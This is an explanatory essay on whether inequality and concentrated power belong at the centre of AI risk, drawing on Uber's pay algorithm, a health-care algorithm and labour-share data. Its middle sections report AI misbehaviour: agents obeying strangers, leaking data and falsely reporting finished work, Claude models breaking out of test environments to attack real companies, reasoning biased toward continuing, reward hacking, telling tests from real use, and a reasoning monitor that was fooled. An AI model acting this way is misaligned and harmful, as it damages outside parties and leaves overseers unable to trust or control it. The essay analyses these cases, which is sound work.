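# Should Inequality and Concentrated Power Be Central Concerns in AI Risk?

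## What is the disagreement about?

Research on AI risk asks how artificial intelligence could harm people and what might prevent it. Much of this research gives a technical account, which explains harm by properties of the AI system, such as errors or dangerous abilities, and by failures of its safeguards. Other researchers start from social-context concerns, or worries about the economic and political setting in which companies and governments build and use AI. That setting includes unequal wealth, rivalry between states, and the small number of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models). It also includes populism, a kind of politics on both left and right that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Researchers disagree about which dangers drive the others, which deserve attention first and, in some cases, whether a danger is real.

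### A system that does what its owner wants

In Britain, Uber used to set fares by the distance and duration of a trip and keep a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, starting in London. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

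*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined what followed, using records that 258 drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Average pay, adjusted for inflation and including time spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Drivers still had to cover fuel, insurance and other costs out of that. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Passengers paid higher prices. For each hour a driver spent on a trip, the amount Uber kept after the driver's pay, but before its own other costs, was 38% higher than it had been from 2020 to early 2022. The shift was hard to see because Uber's average share of the fare stayed at about 25%. But Uber was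 taking a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, so drivers earned less per minute the more the customer paid, as Binns said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2025).

These figures come from volunteers among Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, recruited through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so drivers with a grievance may well be over-represented. A before-and-after comparison also cannot fully separate the algorithm's effects from those of other changes in 2023, and some drivers blamed their longer waits on the number of new recruits. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber's spokesperson replied, "we do not recognise the figures", and said that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, more than in the same period a year earlier. That total is compatible with lower hourly pay if there were more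 drivers or they worked longer hours.

Worker Info Exchange International has since sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. Economists the group commissioned estimated that affected UK drivers lose an average of £5,300 a year. Uber categorically rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

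If the study is roughly right, the system had no technical fault. Nobody hacked it, and it showed no misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. It brought in more money per hour for the company that owned it. This is the pattern that most worries people with social-context concerns, because a more capable system in the same hands could do the same to many more people. A safety researcher may see a pay dispute that is serious for the drivers but that a court, a union or a new law could still correct. Loss of control would be different in kind, because people could no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

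### Inequality and power

The drivers have two complaints, and it helps to keep them apart. One is about money. Inequality is a matter of how income and wealth are spread across people, and economists follow one part of it through the labour share, the part of a country's income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. (Published measures of the labour share differ in what they count.)

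The other complaint is about who decides. Uber chose the new pricing, stopped showing passengers' fares in drivers' weekly statements and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. One driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to it all "because we do not have any other option". Power is concentrating when a few people or organisations hold a growing share of economic, political or military control. A useful test is whether they can decide for others who have no practical way to refuse or remove them.

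Inequality and concentrated power can each exist without the other. If AI tools doubled the income of engineers and halved that of clerks, inequality would be steep. But if dozens of competing firms sold those tools and voters could still remove the government, nobody would command everyone else. Alternatively, a ruler could share the proceeds of AI equally and keep order with the automated army and police described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), made up of drones and robots designed to obey with total loyalty. No strike or uprising could succeed against that force, even though incomes would be equal.

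Ownership and control can also separate within a single institution. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) distinguishes larger pools of capital from more concentrated authority over where the capital goes. In a pension fund, for example, millions of people may have a stake while a handful of managers direct the fund. Power also doesn't have to take the form of wealth. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (research and information), narrative (media and communication), authoritative (law and institutions) and physical (armies, police and infrastructure).

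Still, money and power tend to reinforce each other. The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm which dominates its market can afford political influence and has good reason to seek it, and that this influence then helps to protect its dominance. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, applies the idea of this loop to the materials and equipment behind AI. One part of the loop is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry that lawmakers meant them to restrain.

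Surveys often merge inequality and concentrated power because the two occur together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The 272 experts placed "power centralization" among the five most severe AI risks, but that item also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The ranking therefore doesn't show how much the experts feared rulers whom nobody could remove and how much they feared a wider gap between rich and poor.

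### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts were sorting AI's dangers into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is deliberately using AI to cause harm, for instance by sending fake audio or video to trick people into giving up their passwords. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies such as making engineers more careful or restricting criminals' access to AI.

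Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third perspective, structure. Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and relations between people, firms and states, without an accident or a malicious user. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI became good enough at combining sensor data to locate a rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival could no longer count on striking back. In a crisis it would then have a reason to strike early, even if its aims were purely defensive. A war could begin this way even if every AI system worked properly and none took part in the fighting. They compare this to the role of railways in 1914. On one reading, which historians still debate, interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

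In such cases, changing one person's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

The social setting also influences the technology. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Such pressure on competing firms or states to give up safety for speed is called race dynamics.

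*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, counts the crash as both an accident and a structural harm, because it treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate category. On this view, one can ask how much incentives contributed to a particular danger and how much changing them would reduce it, but it makes little sense to ask what fraction of AI risk is structural. One commenter objected to calling the crash an accident, since the engineers must have realised that they were making the car less safe. There was also a suggestion in the comments to borrow a scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. The scale also fits the pay algorithm. If the drivers' figures are right, their lower pay was a side effect of the pursuit of revenue, rather than a malfunction or anybody's goal.

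More recent classifications still include the social setting but define its scope differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and covers labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists power concentration as a systemic risk and adds "risk amplifiers", conditions that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recognises structural risks but leaves them out of its scope, arguing that they are a much bigger category in which each risk needs its own approach, and that they are harder for a developer to address because they often require new norms or institutions. The choice of scheme affects how risks are ranked. Someone who treats the social setting as a separate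 category can rank it below misuse and malfunction, but if it also contributes to those risks, the ranking leaves out part of its effect.

### Four meanings of "central"

People who call inequality and concentrated power central to AI risk can mean at least four things:

- *A cause.* The social setting makes other AI harms likelier, as competition made the 2018 crash likelier.
- *A catastrophe.* Extreme concentration of power, or extreme inequality, would be a disaster in itself, even if every AI system worked properly.
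- *A condition.* Any remedy for misuse or misalignment must avoid giving a few firms or officials control that nobody can check.
- *A first claim.* Money and research time should go to these concerns before they go to others.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another without contradiction. A researcher may agree that race dynamics cause careless releases but reject the first claim, believing that the next million pounds would do more good in technical alignment research because research grants will not end the rivalry between the United States and China. A campaigner who finds talk of catastrophe overblown may want the same million spent on workers and on people treated unfairly by automated decisions, because they are already being harmed.

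A person can fear concentrated power as a catastrophe while doubting that it does much to make AI systems malfunction. For example, a coup that relies on an automated army needs machines that obey the plotters, so progress in making AI systems follow their owners' instructions would help the plotters.

The condition matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Banning the release of the most capable ones would make misuse harder, but it would also leave the best AI with a few companies and the governments that oversee them. Someone who accepts the condition may still support the ban but, unlike someone who looks only at misuse, will first want to know who checks the companies.

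People disagree partly about what counts as a catastrophe. In their survey, Saeri and colleagues included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, and a global collapse of democracy or "authoritarian lock-in". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves its most extreme category for human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term future and every realistic means of regaining it. A bad recession would meet the survey's definition but fall far short of this category. It is harder to say whether a dictatorship that relied on AI would belong in it. The dictatorship would have to be permanent, and the answer would also depend on whether humanity has lost its influence if a few people keep theirs.

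Each meaning also needs a different kind of evidence. Whether the social setting causes other harms can be studied with case histories and data, much of which may already exist. Whether power could concentrate beyond recovery depends partly on machines that nobody has built. The condition depends on a judgement about legitimate authority as much as on facts. Assessing the first claim requires comparing what extra effort would achieve in different places, and knowing the size of a danger is not enough to make that comparison.

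### The main positions

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe the two camps often presented in public debate, AI ethics and AI alignment, as stereotypes. They write that the camps overlap and that people within each disagree. People in both worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policies. There are at least five positions relevant to the question of inequality and power.

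Political economists hold that a technology's effect on ordinary people depends on who controls its use. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that technical progress does not bring shared prosperity by itself. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) asks who will control the people who control the AI.

Critics from AI ethics, a field that grew partly out of work on algorithmic bias, think AI does harm by reflecting and amplifying existing prejudice and inequality. They give priority to the people who are already worst off, and they generally consider the chance of uncontrollable AI negligible for the foreseeable future.

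Some safety researchers worry mainly about seizures of power. Like the alignment camp, they expect very capable AI, but they fear that a small group could take over a state using AI systems that work exactly as intended.

Other safety researchers put misalignment first. They expect developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, and they think misalignment in such systems would wipe out rich and poor alike, along with any reforms won by then.

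Finally, some people expect ordinary politics to cope with AI's effects. Carvalho, who disputes this view, describes it as the belief that AI is one more step in a long history of automation, and that societies will absorb its effects, some of them bad, much as they absorbed earlier waves, which did not end in mass unemployment.

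## How do technical accounts explain near-term harm, and what do they leave out?

A technical account explains a harm as a chain of four steps. An AI system has a fault or a dangerous ability, some situation triggers it, a safeguard fails to stop it, and people suffer the consequences. An engineer can then look for the easiest step to block. Sienicki and Sienicki, who apply a longer version of the chain to the worst disasters, ask for separate evidence at each step. A laboratory test may prove that a fault exists, but researchers still have to show how far the damage would spread and whether people could repair it.

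### From a cleaning robot to frontier models

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in 2016, is an early statement of this approach. The paper is about accidents, and its running example is an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room and its goal doesn't mention vases. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision, an example of reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the job). Its owner cannot check every decision, so it has to work with little supervision. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new methods, and strategies it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

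For each problem, the paper proposed experiments that researchers could run on the systems of the day. It listed fairness, deliberate abuse and the economic effects of machine learning as related problems, but left them to others. This division of labour made the technical problems easier to study, but it left out why a company would sell an unsafe robot.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, covers far more. Governments at the AI safety summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series, and Bengio and colleagues, a group of more than 100 experts, had full discretion over its content. The report reviews evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

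Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, and that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools could be misused. Safeguards were improving but still had serious limits. IISD, a sustainable development institute, notes that misuse is especially hard to prevent and trace with open-weight models. Some models had also learned to distinguish safety tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test had become weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, risks are increasing because safety practices cannot keep up.

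Sienicki and Sienicki write this lag as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where the first term is what AI systems can do and the second is people's capacity to understand, restrain and interrupt them. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control. Neither term has agreed units, so the formula is shorthand rather than a measurement. A widening gap also doesn't prove danger, since safeguards may have started out stronger than necessary.

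The 2026 report also recommends a broader range of safeguards than the 2016 paper, including stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. On this view, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is part of the defence, even though it has no influence on how developers train models. A hospital's ability to do this depends partly on its funding, so the technical account already involves the social question of who has resources.

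### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

The robot in 2016 was imaginary, but by February 2026 researchers could study real agents that had a computer and an email account. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of six such agents, set up with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI assistants. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a human owner, its own virtual machine, a memory that lasted between conversations, and access to a chat server. The agents could run commands and rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

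The paper describes eleven cases. Agents carried out requests from people who were not their owners, gave away private information, and used computing resources without limit. One passed unsafe instructions to another agent without being asked. Several reported that they had finished a job when they had not. In another case, an agent wrecked its owner's email setup to protect another person's secret, but never checked that the secret was gone. The agents also resisted some attacks, for example by refusing to help forge emails.

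These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, they had put few restrictions on the agents, and the software was often buggy. Developers have also released more capable models since.

According to Shapira and colleagues, the agents caused harm because they had no reliable way to determine whom they served, when a task was beyond them, or who could see what they posted. Better engineering could fix some of this. But a language model receives both instructions and data as text, so it cannot reliably distinguish which words come from someone with authority over it. The researchers consider this a basic feature of current designs and warn that more capable agents with the same weakness could be less safe.

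It is less clear who should be held responsible for the damage. The paper lists several parties who might be responsible in the email case: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers who allowed unrestricted commands, and the company that trained the model. Legal scholars it cites would hold AI companies liable for defective design, or make them give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense, so that safer products would be profitable.

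The paper's ethics statement sets out an "alternative ethical perspective" on which the most urgent and tractable harms come mainly from powerful states and companies deliberately using AI for surveillance, control of information, automation of labour and military force. This perspective treats attention to political economy, decentralisation, accountability and safeguards against concentrated power as "foundational conditions for sustainable long-term safety". The statement argues that reducing other risks may depend on first correcting the imbalance in who controls AI.

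None of the eleven cases tests that argument. Most of them show agents failing their owners, whereas the ethics statement is about systems that serve powerful owners well. An agent that could always recognise its owner would have avoided several of these failures, but it would also be more useful to an owner who wanted to spy on employees. One case study touches on power more directly. It concerns how agents reflect the model supplier's values, which an owner did not choose and may not notice.

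### When Claude left the exercise

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September it added a fourth (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

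All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The fourth incident, in January, involved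 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model, but it changed its mind within six weeks. The July report had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the internet as a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same outputs without the history of the run, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

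Anthropic concluded that the model pursued a narrow task recklessly and showed biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

In the technical account, the fault was biased and reckless behaviour in models with strong hacking skills. The trigger was an exercise that the models could not complete as intended, on a machine with an open connection. The safeguards failed because Anthropic had turned off the filters that protect its released models, as is standard in such tests, and was relying mostly on the test environment being sealed. The resulting harm was break-ins at outside organisations.

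If this reading is right, a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, and better training should make the behaviour rarer. Anthropic has tried to check the second prediction in a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. One weakness of this comparison, which Anthropic admits, is that the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

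The remedies follow from this chain of causes: isolating the tests, telling the model which systems are off limits, blocking suspicious actions as they happen, and improving the training. On training, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on reward hacking, the old problem of the robot that switches off its vision. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. It did not misbehave to the same degree before that training. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the real incidents but has not found a single root cause.

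A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event needs more than a simple fix. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, after reading the reasoning, it concluded, as the model had, that nothing real was at stake.

### The same incidents, read through incentives

The precautions that would have helped were already known. Anthropic itself wrote that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs live could have revealed the problem sooner. A social account is concerned with why nobody had taken these precautions.

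According to Anthropic's August post, by spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company wrote that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

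Someone who stresses race dynamics would infer that competition caused the oversight, though Anthropic doesn't say so. They can point out that the same post asks for coordinated pacing across the industry to guard against a race to the bottom. But the freeze counts against a crude version of this explanation, since a company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to have ordered it.

The incentives to look for problems afterwards were also weak. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The next day it found the first three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, and it notified the affected organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The first search missed a set of records, so the January incident was not discovered until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar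 severity.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). But loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents by choice. At a hearing in August, a state emergency official said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

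The draft law was broader. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and took developers' risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The state's public records law also does not cover the incident reports that companies do file, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

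This looks like regulatory capture, though the evidence is mixed. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), so legislators had their own reason to ask for less. Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI opposed it but now wants a stricter version that would cover models that can breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI may have learned from its own incident, or it may prefer to help write a rule that it expects anyway.

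The organisations that Claude attacked had no say in Anthropic's tests but had to deal with the break-ins. The break-ins also exposed people whose details were in the organisations' databases, even though those people had never dealt with Anthropic. Investors got more warning. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's registration statement for a planned share sale contained over 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity".

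Outside checks also depend on the company's consent. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. But when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Competition between developers may therefore limit what the public learns, even from reviews that a company has agreed to.

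If incentives are the deeper cause, checks would stay weakest where failures harm the developer least, such as in contractors' work, and companies with quite different models would have similar incidents. The remedies would then be lower reporting thresholds, audits that developers cannot veto, and liability for harm to outsiders. A Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over it.

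The series of disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta fits the social prediction, but two other facts fit the technical account better. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so the usual precautions might not have contained them. And the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. Commercial pressure may have shaped how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but the behaviour still appeared when a public body ran the test.

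### A health-care algorithm from the 2010s

Both accounts apply to an older algorithm that was much simpler than a modern language model. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which drew on patient records from 2013 to 2015. American hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra care to people with complex needs.

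The algorithm scored patients by the predicted cost of their care, which its makers used as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted cost well, but the US health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. As a result, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the cut-off score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

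The researchers simulated a correction in which sicker Black patients replaced healthier White patients until the health gap at the cut-off closed. The Black share of flagged patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is an estimate of the size of the bias, and a practical fix would have a smaller effect. When the researchers trained one model to predict cost and another to predict chronic illness, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the cost model and 26.7% in the illness model. They also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced one measure of the bias by 84%.

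The technical explanation is that the designers chose the wrong target, much as the imaginary robot's owner rewarded it for seeing no mess. Anyone with the records could test this explanation, and changing the target involved no change to American society. The social account explains why cost was the wrong target. Cost matches need only if patients with equal needs get equal care. The social account also explains why the error could last, since hospitals and insurers had good records of spending and a direct interest in it, while patients who missed out had no way to see their scores. It also shows a problem that the new target doesn't fix. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses on record, so even a model that predicts illness can underestimate that patient's needs.

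### What each account can show

Technical explanations are clearly easier to test. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 with different evidence and retrained the health-care model on a different target, and either experiment could have shown that their explanation was wrong. Experiments on the model later showed that Anthropic's July diagnosis was wrong, or at least badly incomplete.

Explanations based on incentives are hard to test, because nobody can rerun 2026 with fewer competing AI companies. They can also fit opposite outcomes fairly easily. If Anthropic had kept quiet, critics could have attributed its silence to self-interest. When it published, Constellation Research asked in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the disclosure was marketing. If self-interest can explain both silence and disclosure, neither is much evidence of self-interest.

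Some social claims can still be tested. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Where states set different reporting thresholds, researchers can compare how many incidents become known and how long victims wait to learn of them. If a lower threshold made no difference to either, that would be evidence against the claim that weak disclosure duties kept incidents hidden.

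The evidence so far that the social setting helps cause near-term harm is stronger for some steps than for others. In the health-care case, inequality was part of the fault itself because it was in the data. In the Claude incidents, the social setting best explains why simple precautions were missing, why victims learned so late and why outsiders bore the harm. It explains the fault itself less well, because a developer under no competitive pressure would have had more time to study the behaviour of Mythos 5 but would still have needed the experiments to find out what was wrong.

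## Is AI making economies more unequal?

The Uber drivers lost income to the owner of an algorithm without losing their jobs. Economists who expect AI to widen inequality usually focus on a different process, in which machines take over paid work and the income from it goes to the machines' owners. Economists call machines, buildings, software and other productive assets capital, and far fewer people own much capital than earn a wage. A shift from wages to capital income therefore tends to concentrate income overall.

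### From wages to capital

Suppose, for illustration, that the richest tenth of people receive 30% of all wages and 70% of all capital income. If wages and capital income each make up half of national income, the richest tenth get 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 50%, or 50% of the total. If the labour share falls to 30%, they get 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 70%, or 58%. The gap widens even though everyone's share of wages and share of capital income stay the same.

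Everyone else's share of income drops from 50% to 42%. They still end up with more money than before if total income rises by more than about 19%, but they fall further behind the rich. Who owns capital matters as much as automation does. If the richest tenth received only 30% of capital income, their share of all income would stay at 30% however far the labour share fell.

People own very unequal amounts of wealth. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), that the top tenth of American households held 59% of wealth and the bottom half less than 3%. In November he cited a different Federal Reserve survey, in which the top tenth held nearly three quarters. Company shares are even more concentrated, and 42% of Americans owned none in 2022.

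Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) argue that automation can also raise the return on wealth. In their model, firms that automate want more capital, so they pay more for it. People with savings then earn more on each dollar and can save more, while wages at the bottom may stagnate.

Gaps in pay and wealth can move in different directions. If AI mainly replaces lawyers and programmers, their pay may fall towards everyone else's, which would make wages more equal. But well-paid people also tend to own shares, so they could recover part of their lost salary as profit, while a cleaner with no savings would receive none of that profit.

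### When wages rise instead

Firms have been automating work for two centuries, and wages have risen enormously over that time. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain how both can be true by treating production as a list of tasks. When a machine takes over a task, demand for the people who did it falls. But the machine also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more, and firms need more people for the remaining tasks. New technology also creates new tasks. Barr's example is the spreadsheet, which took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping and made accountants more productive.

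Wages suffer most when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces. A self-service till removes a cashier's job, but it saves the shop so little that prices barely fall and few new jobs follow. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2022 that automation of routine work accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016. That was before chatbots, so automation can widen pay gaps without AI. Workers' bargaining power matters too, according to Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Carvalho reports that they predicted in 2023 that AI would lower many people's wages but would not cause mass joblessness.

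*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models what happens to wages if AI keeps improving until it can do nearly everything. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate increasingly complex ones. In their model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, but they collapse if human abilities have a ceiling and machines reach it. Wages can also fall before that point, when automation displaces workers faster than firms build the equipment to employ them elsewhere.

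*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is the most discussed version of the pessimistic case. It starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As owners accumulate capital, each new piece earns less, because someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Meanwhile, workers with more tools earn more.

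The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms can use capital in place of labour. In a standard model, capital's share of income is α(K/Y)^((σ−1)/σ), where K is the stock of capital, Y is output and α is a constant. If capital's share starts at 30% and capital doubles relative to output, the share falls to 15% when σ is 0.5 and rises to about 42% when σ is 2. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States.

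They expect advanced robots and AI to reverse this. Robots that need no human operators stay useful no matter how many there are, so owners can keep accumulating them without running short of workers. The share of income going to capital would then approach 100%.

Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. It could go much higher, because poorer Americans' wealth is largely in their homes, which would gain little from automation. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel conclude that, unless the rich are unprecedentedly generous,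 a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

The argument depends on several conditions, any one of which could fail. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) lists how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, whether some investors earn better returns, who really pays a capital tax, and whether countries could coordinate one. Wear matters because an owner who must replace a robot every three years cannot spend all the income it brings in. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One assumption here is that courts and governments would keep enforcing today's property rights even if almost nobody's work were needed.

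Trammell and Patel acknowledge that if people remain necessary for even some important goods and services, labour's share of income could rise, because spending would shift towards what machines cannot supply. Customers might also pay extra for a human nurse or musician. But if machines could do all work more cheaply than people, and customers did not mind, it is hard to see what would keep wages up. The main uncertainty is how close AI will come to that point, and we cannot determine that from today's statistics.

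### Why the US labour share is falling

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since 1929, when the share was 49.5%, according to official data in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025). *The 45-year decline of the middle class costs you $12,000 a year* (Angelo, 2026) gives the share as 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the fall since 1980 therefore came before the past year, although a drop of 1.8 points in twelve months is fast.

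Gross domestic income is all the income from production in the country, including pay, profits, interest, rent, taxes on production, self-employed people's earnings and an allowance for worn-out equipment. A plumber who owns a business adds to the total but does not count as an employee. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that considers the alarm misplaced, points out that the total also includes imputed rent, the amount homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. When imputed rent rises faster than pay, employees' share of the total falls, even though no company has taken anything from them.

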